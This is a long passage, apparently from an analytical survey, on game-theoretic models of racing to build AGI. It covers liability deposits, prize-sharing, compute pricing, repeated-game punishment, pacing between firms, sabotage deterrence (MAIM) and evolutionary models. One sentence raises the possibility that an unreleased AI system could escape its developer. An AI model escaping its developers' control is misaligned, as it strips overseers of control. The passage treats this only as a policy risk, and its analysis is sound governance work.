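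Private insurers can cover only a limited loss. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives a similar limit, in the low tens of billions, and describes the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons as nearly uninsurable. In 2025 Trout judged that a $20 billion claim would not bankrupt Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but would probably bankrupt smaller start-ups. Requiring that much insurance would add little to what the largest companies could already pay, so its main benefit for them would be the inspections.

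Trout has proposed that governments insure disasters that private insurers will not cover, and charge developers premiums based on risk. There would be no payout for extinction, so the premium for that risk would in effect be a tax on dangerous development. The tax could deter developers even though nobody could collect damages afterwards, provided that the government could estimate the risk well enough to set the price.

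Tan proposes deposits in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, for the same reason. The shared loss *D* cancels in Tan's model, but a private liability *L* that falls only on the leader, the first country to deploy AGI, does not. If the follower gets none of the value *V*, and π is again the chance that AGI is safe and *I* the cost of deploying it, the payoffs are:

- π*V* − (1 − π)(*D* + *L*) − *I* for the leader
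- −(1 − π)*D* for the follower

Leading is now better than following only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*L*)/π. Both countries suffer the disaster, so deployment is worthwhile for the two together only if *V* is above (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π. The two thresholds are equal when *L* is 2*D*, so Tan concludes that the leader's liability should be twice each country's loss from the disaster.

In the earlier example, π is 0.8, *I* is 8 and *D* is 200. Without liability, a country wants to deploy first once AGI is worth 10, even though deployment benefits the two countries together only if AGI is worth more than 110. A liability of 400 raises the country's threshold to exactly 110.

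Tan describes this as eliminating the suicide region, in which countries deploy at an expected loss. That is true if the leader's loss excludes the liability payment. If it includes the payment, the leader breaks even only when AGI is worth 160, and between 110 and 160 it would still rather lead at a loss than follow. The region has moved up from 10–60 without narrowing. Even so, liability prevents deployments that harm the two countries overall.

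Tan answers the objection that nobody can collect damages after an extinction by proposing that the developer post the money before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. The developer would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. This also reduces the sum required. Under Tan's formula, the leader has a 20 per cent chance of paying 400, which is 80 on average. A deposit of 80 deters it just as much if it is certain to lose the deposit for deploying without a certificate.

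Even the smaller sum could be far more than any company or government can afford when *D* stands for global ruin. Tan accepts this and presents the rule as a direction to move in rather than an amount to reach. A partial deposit still raises the value that AGI must have before anyone wants to deploy it first. But a developer that expects to dominate the world may be willing to lose the deposit. Two governments would also need to agree on who holds the money and who issues the certificates.

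### Sharing the prize

A different approach is to make winning less valuable. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate much of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could bring them. The money would benefit humanity broadly.

Tan adapts the idea so that the share goes to the follower. If the follower gets a fraction *f* of the value of safe AGI, leading is better than following only if *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*f*)π). Setting this equal to the point at which deployment benefits both countries together gives:

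*f* = (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

With the same numbers, the necessary share is 40/88, or about 45 per cent. Neither country then wants to deploy first until AGI is worth 110, at which point both expect to break even. Unlike liability, sharing eliminates the suicide region. The necessary share approaches one half as the disaster gets worse. At exactly one half, however, neither country would ever want to deploy first, even if AGI were safe, because the leader would pay the whole cost of deployment for no extra reward.

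The original windfall clause, which gives money to the rest of the world, weakens the race less per dollar than a payment to the loser, though it does more for everybody else. In the RAND example, the countries are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma when the gap between the payoffs for first place (*A*) and second place (*B*) falls below 50. If the winner pays its rival, slightly more than 15 is enough, because the payment lowers *A* to just under 85 and raises *B* to just over 35. If it pays the rest of the world instead, it has to give slightly more than 30, because *B* stays at 20.

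Prize-sharing has an important advantage over punishment because nobody has to find out who raced. The winner gives up part of the prize whether or not it was cautious, so no cautious player can be wrongly accused of racing. But in the example, a penalty above 16 makes caution dominant, while sharing removes the gain from racing completely only if first and second place are worth the same. With a smaller transfer, a player that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

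The winner also has to keep its promise after winning, when it has the least reason to and may be too powerful for anyone to force it. A deposit could help here too. Using both methods, as Tan recommends, seems sensible in most cases, because a smaller prize reduces the penalty needed. If a transfer of 10 reduces the gap from 80 to 60, *g* falls to 12. A penalty above 2 then makes mutual caution an equilibrium, and one above 12 makes caution dominant.

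### Making computing power more expensive

A government or chip supplier could also raise the price of computing power. Careful developers buy chips too, so this would not be a penalty for racing. If the higher price reduced every developer's payoff by 10, whether the developer raced or was cautious, the difference between the two payoffs would stay the same. The higher price can improve safety only by changing how developers divide their computing power between safety and performance.

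Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when this would happen. In their model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all the systems in the race. The exponent β measures how quickly performance grows with the computing power spent on it, and α does the same for safety. A third number, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. Apart from constants:

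- performance = (computing power for performance)^β
- safety = (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's odds by 2^(α − θβ). Cheaper computing power therefore makes identical developers more dangerous, and more expensive computing power makes them safer, if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

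Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, doubling all the computing power lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29 per cent, so a higher price would help. If θ is 0.5, doubling raises the odds by about 19 per cent, so a higher price would do harm. A policy-maker would need to know which case applies, and the answer may well change as systems become more capable.

The supplier could also charge developers different prices. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete, which frees it to concentrate on safety. This assumes that the developer values only winning, and not better performance for its own sake.

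Small subsidies are riskier. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival can make a disaster more likely, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. When safety and performance conflict strongly, helping the more productive developer is better than helping the weaker one, but a modest subsidy to either can be worse than none. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computing the model's equilibria for many sets of parameter values, but did not prove them.

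### When a penalty does harm

A penalty can make racing more attractive if it falls more often on careful developers than on racing ones. Suppose a regulator fines developers for every serious fault discovered. Careful developers find more faults because they test more. If the regulator fines 30 per cent of careful developers but only 20 per cent of racing ones, a fine of 20 costs a careful developer 6 on average and a racing one 4. The advantage of racing against a safe rival rises from 6 to 8, and a larger fine would raise it further.

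A penalty that binds only one side can also fail. Suppose the first country faces an expected penalty of 18 and the second faces none. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second country races whatever the first does. The first plays safe, because it gets 34 by doing so and would get 32 by racing. This leaves it 16 worse off than if neither country faced a penalty, and the world is no safer, because one racer is enough to cause the harm. If the penalty were 10, the first country would race anyway.

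The same one-sided penalty can work in a stag hunt. If the shared harm is 20, the second country prefers to play safe as long as the first does. A penalty of 18 on the first country alone ensures that it plays safe, and the second will too if it believes the penalty will be enforced. Both then get 60. People who argue about whether one country should regulate AI before its rivals may therefore disagree mainly about which game the countries are playing.

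In Gan's simulations, when the weaker country is racing, some rules that lower the risk from the leading country's own AI raise the risk for the world as a whole. Examples are a monthly limit on risk and a compulsory delay before the newest models can help with research. Both rules slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which gives the weaker country time to catch up at a dangerous stage. Requiring the leader to use a minimum share of its computing power for safety spreads the delay more evenly.

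A rule can have a similar effect on companies that work together. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the developer leaves the safety work to the specialist.

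Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, split equally between the two companies, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company earns 3. If the law requires the specialist to deliver a level of at least 1.8, safety falls from 2 to 1.8, because the developer can add nothing and still earn 3.6, while the specialist has to supply the whole 1.8 and earns only 0.36.

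Binding both companies solves the problem. If the developer must supply at least 1.5 and the final product must reach 3, each company adds 1.5 and earns 3.75. Laufer and colleagues compare well-placed rules to a commitment device, because such rules let companies make an investment that each would otherwise leave to the other. A penalty in the AI race can benefit the developers it binds for much the same reason.

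Finally, racing may be less dangerous than the government thinks. Suppose that if either country races, benefits such as new medicines arrive sooner, and that this is worth 12 to each country. If both race, each then gets 62 after the shared harm of 10, compared with 60 if both are cautious. A penalty above 18 would stop the race and leave both slightly worse off. Abraham and colleagues consider it implausible that racing to AGI would be beneficial overall, but the same penalty might also apply to weaker systems, where racing could be beneficial. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier model in which taxes on unsafe development can lead to over-regulation, while subsidies for safe development do not.

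## Punishment by rivals over time

Because the race continues from one model to the next, two rival governments can each threaten to answer the other's racing by racing too, even though nobody can fine them. This threat can keep both cautious, provided that a defector would have time to suffer from the retaliation.

### Why repetition helps

Suppose the two countries in the running example play the same game repeatedly, as if every generation of AI were a separate race with its own prize. The shared harm is 10, so each round is a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, another follows with probability *w*. Each country adopts a *trigger strategy*, playing safe until its rival races and then racing in every later round.

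A country that defects gets 66 instead of 60 in that round. In each later round both countries race, so it gets 50 instead of 60. It can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) later rounds, so it gains 6 once and loses an expected total of 10*w*/(1 − *w*) afterwards. Defection therefore lowers its expected total if *w* is above 0.375. Mutual caution is then an equilibrium, although neither country would be cautious if there were only one round and nobody outside the game punishes defection.

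The *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, generalises this result. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a general version in 1986. Roughly, if a game has no known end and the players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself against hostile rivals. Mutual caution meets this condition, but so do arrangements in which one country is careful more often than the other. Permanent racing also remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't show that caution is likely.

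A *grim trigger*, a trigger strategy that never forgives, is also fragile, because one false report of a secret training run would end caution for good. A milder strategy is to race for one round and then return to safe play. This deters defection if 10*w* is more than 6, so *w* has to be above 0.6 instead of 0.375, but a mistake lowers each country's payoff by only 10.

Countries might also not carry out the harsher threat. Racing is the best reply to a rival that races, so neither country would want to abandon the punishment alone. But both would gain by agreeing to forget the defection and start again. A country that expects its rival to agree to this has little to fear from defecting.

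Repetition doesn't help if the players know which round will be the last. Suppose both countries know that there will be exactly ten. In the tenth round, neither can be punished later for racing, so both race. In the ninth, they know that both will race next time whatever they do now, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter them and they race again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues note that mutual racing throughout is the only equilibrium in this case. Flood and Dresher's experiment showed that people don't always reason this way, but a government could hardly count on that.

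### A game that AGI can end

The race to AGI will end, but no one knows in which round. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a second model in which AGI may arrive in each round. With probability *p* it does not arrive, and the countries choose again. Otherwise it arrives, the countries receive the payoffs in the original table, and the game ends.

In a round without AGI, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each earns *C* if both play safe and *D* if both race. If only one races, it earns *F* and its cautious rival earns *E*. (In earlier sections, *D* was the cost of a disaster and *p* the probability of doom.) Suppose *C* is 3, *D* is 2 and *F* is 5. These values represent a case in which a lone racer profits from having better products than its rival, while two racers spend heavily without either getting ahead.

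If both countries follow a grim trigger, a country that defects gains in one of two ways during that round:

- If AGI arrives, with probability 1 − *p*, it gets 66 instead of 60. In general, the gain is *g* − *c*.
- If AGI does not arrive, it earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of *F* − *C*.

The punishment begins only if AGI has not arrived. From then on both countries race, so the defector loses *c* when AGI eventually comes. It also loses *C* − *D* in each round before then, and it can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) such rounds. Mutual caution is therefore an equilibrium if:

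*p*[*c* + (*C* − *D*)*p*/(1 − *p*)] > (1 − *p*)(*g* − *c*) + *p*(*F* − *C*)

The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the expected gain from defecting. With the numbers above, caution holds when *p* is higher than about 0.41.

| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round, *p* | Expected gain from defecting | Expected punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 17.1 |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
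| 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.41 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 1.0 |

Caution holds here only because of the threat of punishment. If each country had to fix its strategy at the start, a lone racer would do better than a cautious country whether or not AGI arrived, so caution would fail at every value of *p*. Without a threat, caution can hold only if safe play is more profitable than racing in the meantime. For example, if *C* were 5 and *F* were 3, caution would hold when *p* was above 0.75.

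Punishment weakens as AGI gets closer. When *p* is 0.9, the countries can expect to play ten rounds, and a defector will probably spend most of them in a race it started. But when *p* is 0.3, there is a 70 per cent chance that AGI arrives in the same round as the defection, before the rival can respond. The temptation to defect also grows, because the extra chance of winning AGI is worth more than a better interim return.

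Abraham and colleagues keep *p* constant, but acknowledge that AGI may become more likely as knowledge accumulates. This could undermine caution long before AGI is close. If both countries can foresee the round in which *p* will drop too low, they know that they will race from then on. That round then works like a known last round, so caution fails in every earlier round too. Caution can survive only if they are unsure when that round will come. Accurate forecasts of AGI's arrival could therefore make restraint harder.

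Two other assumptions make the model optimistic. The first is that racing changes who reaches AGI first but not how soon anyone does. With *p* fixed at 0.5, a cautious country expects 63 in total and a defector expects 61.5. But if *p* falls to 0.25 once either country races, the defector expects 63.4, because its rival has less time to punish it, while a cautious country still expects 63.

The model also assumes that a race is less profitable than mutual caution before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues find that if *p* is high enough, cooperation is stable whenever *C* is greater than *D*. But companies in a race may well earn more than cautious ones, since they have better products to sell. If *D* is 4 instead of 2, caution holds only when *p* is between about 0.46 and 0.88. When *p* is lower, AGI is too close for the threat of later punishment to deter defection. When *p* is higher,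 the punishment is too mild, because the countries would profit from a race for a long time before they faced the danger.

Faster detection makes caution much easier to sustain. A round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and respond. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive within a year. If countries can respond only once a year, *p* is 0.3 and caution fails. If they can respond every month, *p* is about 0.9 for each round and caution holds easily, even though AGI is no further away.

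### Audits and shared knowledge

Punishing a defector by racing also harms developers that did nothing wrong. If one of five developers defects and the other four respond by racing, all five face the danger. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, suggests a punishment that falls mainly on the defector. Developers would form a consortium, register their training runs in advance and share their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A member would lose access to the shared weights within 72 hours of a verified breach of the rules.

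In Young's model, each developer repeatedly decides whether to cooperate, how much computing power to commit and whether to share what it learns. Sharing adds to a common stock of knowledge that benefits everyone, and Young argues that sharing becomes more attractive as more developers join in. An audit detects defection 80 per cent of the time, but auditors visit only a random selection of developers at each step. If they visit one in four, they have a 20 per cent chance of catching a particular defector in that step. In the one-round game with a shared harm of 10, that lower chance would raise the fine needed for mutual caution from 7.5 to 30.

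According to Young's Theorem 1, universal cooperation is an equilibrium if shared knowledge is valuable enough, verification is cheap enough and sanctions are severe enough. The paper only sketches a proof, using Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem for games with perfect public monitoring. That theorem doesn't cover Young's model, because the auditors miss a fifth of the defectors they inspect. Other folk theorems allow for imperfect monitoring, but they require further conditions that Young does not check in the sketch.

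A more basic difficulty is that the theorem's conditions make the sanctions unnecessary. Suppose a developer gains 9 in each round from defecting and values the next round at 90 per cent of the current one. Theorem 1 then requires sanctions of at least 10 and a benefit from cooperation that exceeds the sanctions. A cooperating developer therefore gets more than 10, compared with 9 from defecting. It would cooperate even if nobody punished defectors, because shared knowledge has already removed the prisoner's dilemma.

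Whether knowledge could be that valuable is an empirical question, but it seems doubtful for leading companies, whose main asset is often knowledge their rivals lack. An expelled defector could also keep any weights it had already downloaded, so it would lose access only to the group's later discoveries.

Theorem 2 puts an upper limit on the probability of defection:

1/(1 + audit frequency × severity of sanctions × time between milestones)

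If the product in the denominator is 4, for example, the probability is at most 20 per cent. More frequent audits and heavier sanctions plausibly deter defection, but Young supports the formula with an intuition instead of a proof. The limit also stays the same however much a defector stands to gain, which can't be right in general. Young's main contribution is the idea of punishing defectors by exclusion, which harms the punishers much less than a race would, although the theorems don't establish that exclusion would work.

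### Firms that can slow down and speed up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh give a more careful account of how rivals can restrain each other. In their model, two firms continuously choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so it never falls, but a firm that has paused can resume at any time. Each firm immediately sees any change in its rival's capability.

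A safety threshold also rises steadily, representing progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness. Its speed is written *v* here because the paper's letter for it, *g*, already stands for the racing gain. Since *v* is between 0 and 1, a racing firm advances faster than the threshold. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, disaster can strike at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A pause above the threshold therefore leaves the firms in danger until the threshold catches up. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

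Until then, a firm's profit is exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability), where α > β > 0. (These differ from the α and β in the model of computing power.) A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but if both advance equally, both earn more.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the *racing profile*, both firms always move at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race a little further but then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, they:

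- race while they are below the threshold
- keep pace with it, at speed *v*, once they reach it
- pause if they are slightly above it
- race if they are far above it

Firms race in the last case because safety would take too long to catch up and they would give up too much by waiting. Those that let safety fall far behind can therefore lose the chance to pace, even if they would have been willing to pace earlier.

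The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, λ. This is the constant hazard that would make permanent racing, starting from the threshold, worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual hazard. There are three regions:

| Effective hazard | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *v*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − *v*)(α − β) and (1 − *v*)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *v*)α | Pacing only |

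These boundaries are easiest to understand when the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. If two level firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *v*)(α − β), but disaster arrives at rate λ. When λ is smaller than the extra growth, both prefer a race. The upper boundary concerns a leader whose rival always races. If the leader slows to speed *v*, it gives up growth of (1 − *v*)α and avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. When λ is larger than the growth it gives up, slowing is worthwhile even though the rival won't reciprocate.

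With α at 2, β at 1 and *v* at 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples the effective hazard is 0.9, so the firms could end up either racing or pacing. If a firm on the threshold has a small lead over a rival that always races, it expects a payoff of 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit from racing too, but only 0.3396 from slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing. Much as in a stag hunt, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone.

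Faster progress on safety favours pacing, because a firm then gives up less growth by staying within the threshold. If *v* rises to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Greater danger and more patient firms also favour pacing. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm, if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival sees a defection at once and responds, so the defector never gets a significant lead. A firm considering defection is therefore choosing between pacing together and racing together. Pacing is an equilibrium wherever both firms prefer it to racing together, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears. In the RAND table, both firms always have that preference, yet caution is stable only if the shared harm exceeds the racing gain.

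Fudenberg and Koh also show that a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing for a wider range of profit functions. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − *v*)α, the threat works if and only if each firm always prefers pacing together to racing together. Above that level, a firm might not carry out a threat to race forever, but the threat may then be unnecessary for pacing.

This benefits the firms, but not necessarily everyone else, because the only loss from a disaster in the model is the firms' own profits. When the effective hazard is 0.4 in the example, both firms prefer to race, and neither wants to restrain the other. The public might think that hazard far too high. Reciprocity can't help in that case, and an outside penalty or greater concern for the public would have to change the firms' preferences.

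### Hidden progress and hidden restraint

AI companies usually have stronger models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see a new capability only when the firm deploys it, which is also when it starts to generate profits and danger. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of (1 − *v*)*L* before its rival responds, and if the rival then races at the same speed, the defector keeps that lead.

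Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is low, and can survive at any lag if it is high. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. The following limits come from the model's formulas, with α = 2, β = 1, *v* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

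| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger only just justifies restraint. A firm can benefit from revealing its internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator, because its rival then has less to fear. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium however quickly firms can detect defection, so openness alone doesn't guarantee restraint.

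The game-theoretic model may also understate the problem, because a company can use an unreleased AI system to build the next one, and such a system could escape or be obtained by people who would misuse it. The danger can therefore begin before rivals know that anything has changed.

Firms also need to notice when a rival has slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If the news takes too long to reach the rival, the firm that stops falls behind, and the danger continues because the rival does not stop in time. Racing until disaster strikes then becomes an equilibrium.

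Faster news can make matters worse if the firms distrust each other. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival would never stop. The firms can still coordinate on stopping if news takes, say, three units of time to arrive on average. If it takes between about 2.3 and 0.6 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping becomes likely again only when news travels faster still.

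When firms learn quickly whether a rival has really stopped, each loses little by waiting to see, so neither stops first. If they learn very quickly, however, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow almost at once. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none for firms that plan to stop on an agreed date.

### Why shared danger deters in one model and not another

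Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger makes firms more careful, while Tan finds that the danger cancels out of each country's decision. The findings differ because restraint has different effects in the two models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's pause is visible and reversible. Its rival can respond by pausing too, which reduces the danger, and the firm can resume if the rival doesn't pause. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, one irreversible deployment ends the game, so a country can't make its rival more careful by holding back.

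Gradual, visible progress seems to matter more than the freedom to resume after stopping. Stopping is permanent in *Racing to Ruin*, but firms that can observe each other still stop before the danger becomes too great, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too.

If rivals don't respond, one company's restraint achieves little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that take 18 months to get through a period of rapid AI progress. A common rule on the share of resources they devote to research would stretch this to 69 months. But if only one laboratory holds back, the race does not slow down, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up. A company that slows down hoping to set an example is betting that its rivals have adopted something like the pacing profile.

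The models may describe different stages of the same race. Companies now release new AI systems every few months and can react to one another, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions better than Tan's. That would change if a single system could decide the race within days. Developers who foresee this have less reason to be careful now, as in the RAND model when *p* falls.

### The threat of sabotage

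A country that has fallen too far behind to punish its rival by racing might still be able to attack the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to endanger their survival. The paper argued that, with the right precautions, this could become a stable form of deterrence, which it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja defended the proposal later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

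*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating attacks, from hacking and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. If the threat of attack works, countries police themselves and nobody has to carry it out. American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's show that states are willing to sabotage dangerous projects. But Iran was much weaker than its attackers and Germany was already at war with the Allies, so these cases are weak evidence of how two nuclear powers would behave in peacetime.

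In the running example, sabotage must do more than cancel a racer's lead to deter racing. Suppose a strike succeeds half the time, and success restores the payoffs of mutual caution. If the racer loses nothing else, it expects 63, the average of 60 if the strike succeeds and 66 if it fails, which is still more than the 60 it gets from mutual caution. A successful strike must therefore also inflict a further loss, such as ruined equipment. With a 50 per cent chance of success, mutual caution becomes an equilibrium if this loss is more than 6. With a 25 per cent chance, the loss must be more than 18.

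The threatened country also has to be willing to strike. If it still has time to race, it can expect 50 without a strike and 60 after a successful one, so a strike that works half the time is worth 5. A 1 per cent chance of starting a war in which it would lose 1,000 is an expected loss of 10, so the threat is not credible. If it is too late to race, the country can expect only 34 without a strike. The same strike is then worth 13, which justifies the risk. The threat therefore becomes credible at a late stage, when the racing country may be close to success and mistakes would be most dangerous.

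A government that regards defeat as the end of its independence would have even more reason to strike. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that America's adversaries might risk nuclear war to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage in AI. This willingness makes the threat of a strike more believable but also more frightening, because fear of defeat could lead a government to attack a rival that was not racing.

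*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that AI lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can be confident of retaliating. In AI, it is unclear which activities should provoke a response, and states have a limited view of each other's projects and may not know who sabotaged them. If engineers mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary fault, it may delay their project, but their government won't learn that racing brings punishment and so won't be deterred.

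*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of extinction from AI, raises similar doubts about where the red lines are and whether anybody could monitor them. It also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress, and warns that huge stakes and great uncertainty would make each side's calculations volatile. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that nations would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal acknowledges.

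Poor visibility weakens every form of punishment by rivals, but some mistaken punishments are easier to reverse than others. A country that starts racing because it wrongly suspects its rival can slow down again when it learns the truth, but a country that has bombed a data centre cannot undo the attack, and the victim may retaliate before anyone establishes what happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would want to sabotage dangerous projects with or without a doctrine, so it is better to channel that impulse. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends agreeing in advance on how attacks would escalate, making data centres more transparent and building them far from cities. These precautions seem worthwhile even if MAIM would not prevent a race, since they would make an attack less deadly and a misunderstanding less likely. But they require a good deal of cooperation, and the governments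 involved are supposed to be relying on deterrence because they cannot cooperate.

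## Sanctions in populations of developers

The players in the earlier models work out what their rivals will do and choose the best reply. Developers may instead simply copy whoever is doing well. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts have modelled the AI race on this assumption, using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. In their models, sanctions can stop developers from racing, but sometimes the developers would all have been better off racing.

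### Copying what succeeds

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone uses it, the few who try something else do worse. Nobody has a reason to copy them, so the new strategy disappears. This is similar to a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't require anyone to work out their best strategy.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate a population of 100 developers. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability:

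1/(1 + exp(−β × the other's lead))

Here β, which is unrelated to the β of earlier models, measures how strongly a rival's success influences whether a developer copies it. When β is 0.1, a developer copies a rival whose payoff is 10 higher with a probability of 73 per cent, and one with an equal payoff with a probability of 50 per cent. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

These random trials can move the population from one strategy to the other when both are stable. A large population spends most of its time with the risk-dominant strategy, the one that is harder to displace.

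### The race game

Two developers compete to complete *W* steps of development. A safe developer completes one step per round, and a racing developer completes *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. In each round they share a benefit *b* from selling their current products, in proportion to their speeds. Playing safe costs *a* per round. The first to finish wins a prize *V*, which they split if they finish together. A developer that has raced throughout then loses everything it has earned with probability *r*. (The papers call the prize *B*, the cost of safety *c* and the risk *p*ᵣ.)

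The payoffs to one developer in a single round, before the prize and the risk, are:

| | The rival plays safe | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer plays safe** | *b*/2 − *a* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *a* |
| **The developer races** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | *b*/2 |

In the main example *b* is 4, *a* is 1 and *s* is 1.5. Two safe developers then get 1 each per round and two racers get 2 each, while a lone racer gets 2.4 and its safe rival 0.6. Both developers do better when both race than when both are safe, so a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, and only the risk of disaster gives them a reason to be careful.

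Each developer follows one of three strategies:

- *Always safe* plays safe in every round.
- *Always unsafe* races in every round.
- *Conditionally safe* plays safe in the first round and then does whatever its rival did in the round before.

Suppose the race takes 100 steps, the prize is 10,000 and the risk is 60 per cent. Two safe developers share the prize after 100 rounds, so each gets 50 per round, or 51 with sales. A racer facing a safe rival finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, which is 150 per round, or 152.4 with sales. It can expect to keep 40 per cent of that, or 61, while its rival gets 0.6. Two racers finish together and expect 30.8 each. Over the whole race, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both do worse if both race than if both are safe.

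Other levels of risk produce different games. A safe developer always gets 51 against a safe rival and 0.6 against a racer, while a racer gets:

| Risk of disaster | Against a safe rival | Against a racer | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121.9 | 61.6 | Deadlock | Racing |
| 60% | 61.0 | 30.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing |
| 70% | 45.7 | 23.1 | Stag hunt | Racing |
| 90% | 15.2 | 7.7 | Stag hunt | Safe play |

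At 70 per cent, always safe is evolutionarily stable, because a lone racer gets 45.7 while everyone else gets 51. But once more than about a fifth of the population races, the racers do better than the others, who then copy them. To return to safety, about four fifths of the population would have to become careful at once. Racing therefore prevails in the long run, even though safety is stable and everyone would prefer it.

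### Short races and long races

When the prize is large compared with the income from sales, developers are better off all playing safe if *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safe play spreads only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. It includes all of the prisoner's dilemma and the part of the stag hunt where racing is risk-dominant.

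Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. A conditionally safe developer answers racing with racing, but only from the second round, when its rival is already half a step ahead. From then on they move at the same speed, so the rival still takes the whole prize. (People do seem to retaliate like this. When Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of the game, players were more likely to race after their rival had done so.)

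Taking away a racer's sales income doesn't help either. The limits stay the same even if regulators catch racers in half of all rounds and take that round's income each time, because this income is only 2.4 of the 152.4 a lone racer averages. In the example with a 60 per cent risk, the expected penalty would have to exceed about 10 per round to make mutual caution an equilibrium, and about 20 to make safe play spread among imitators.

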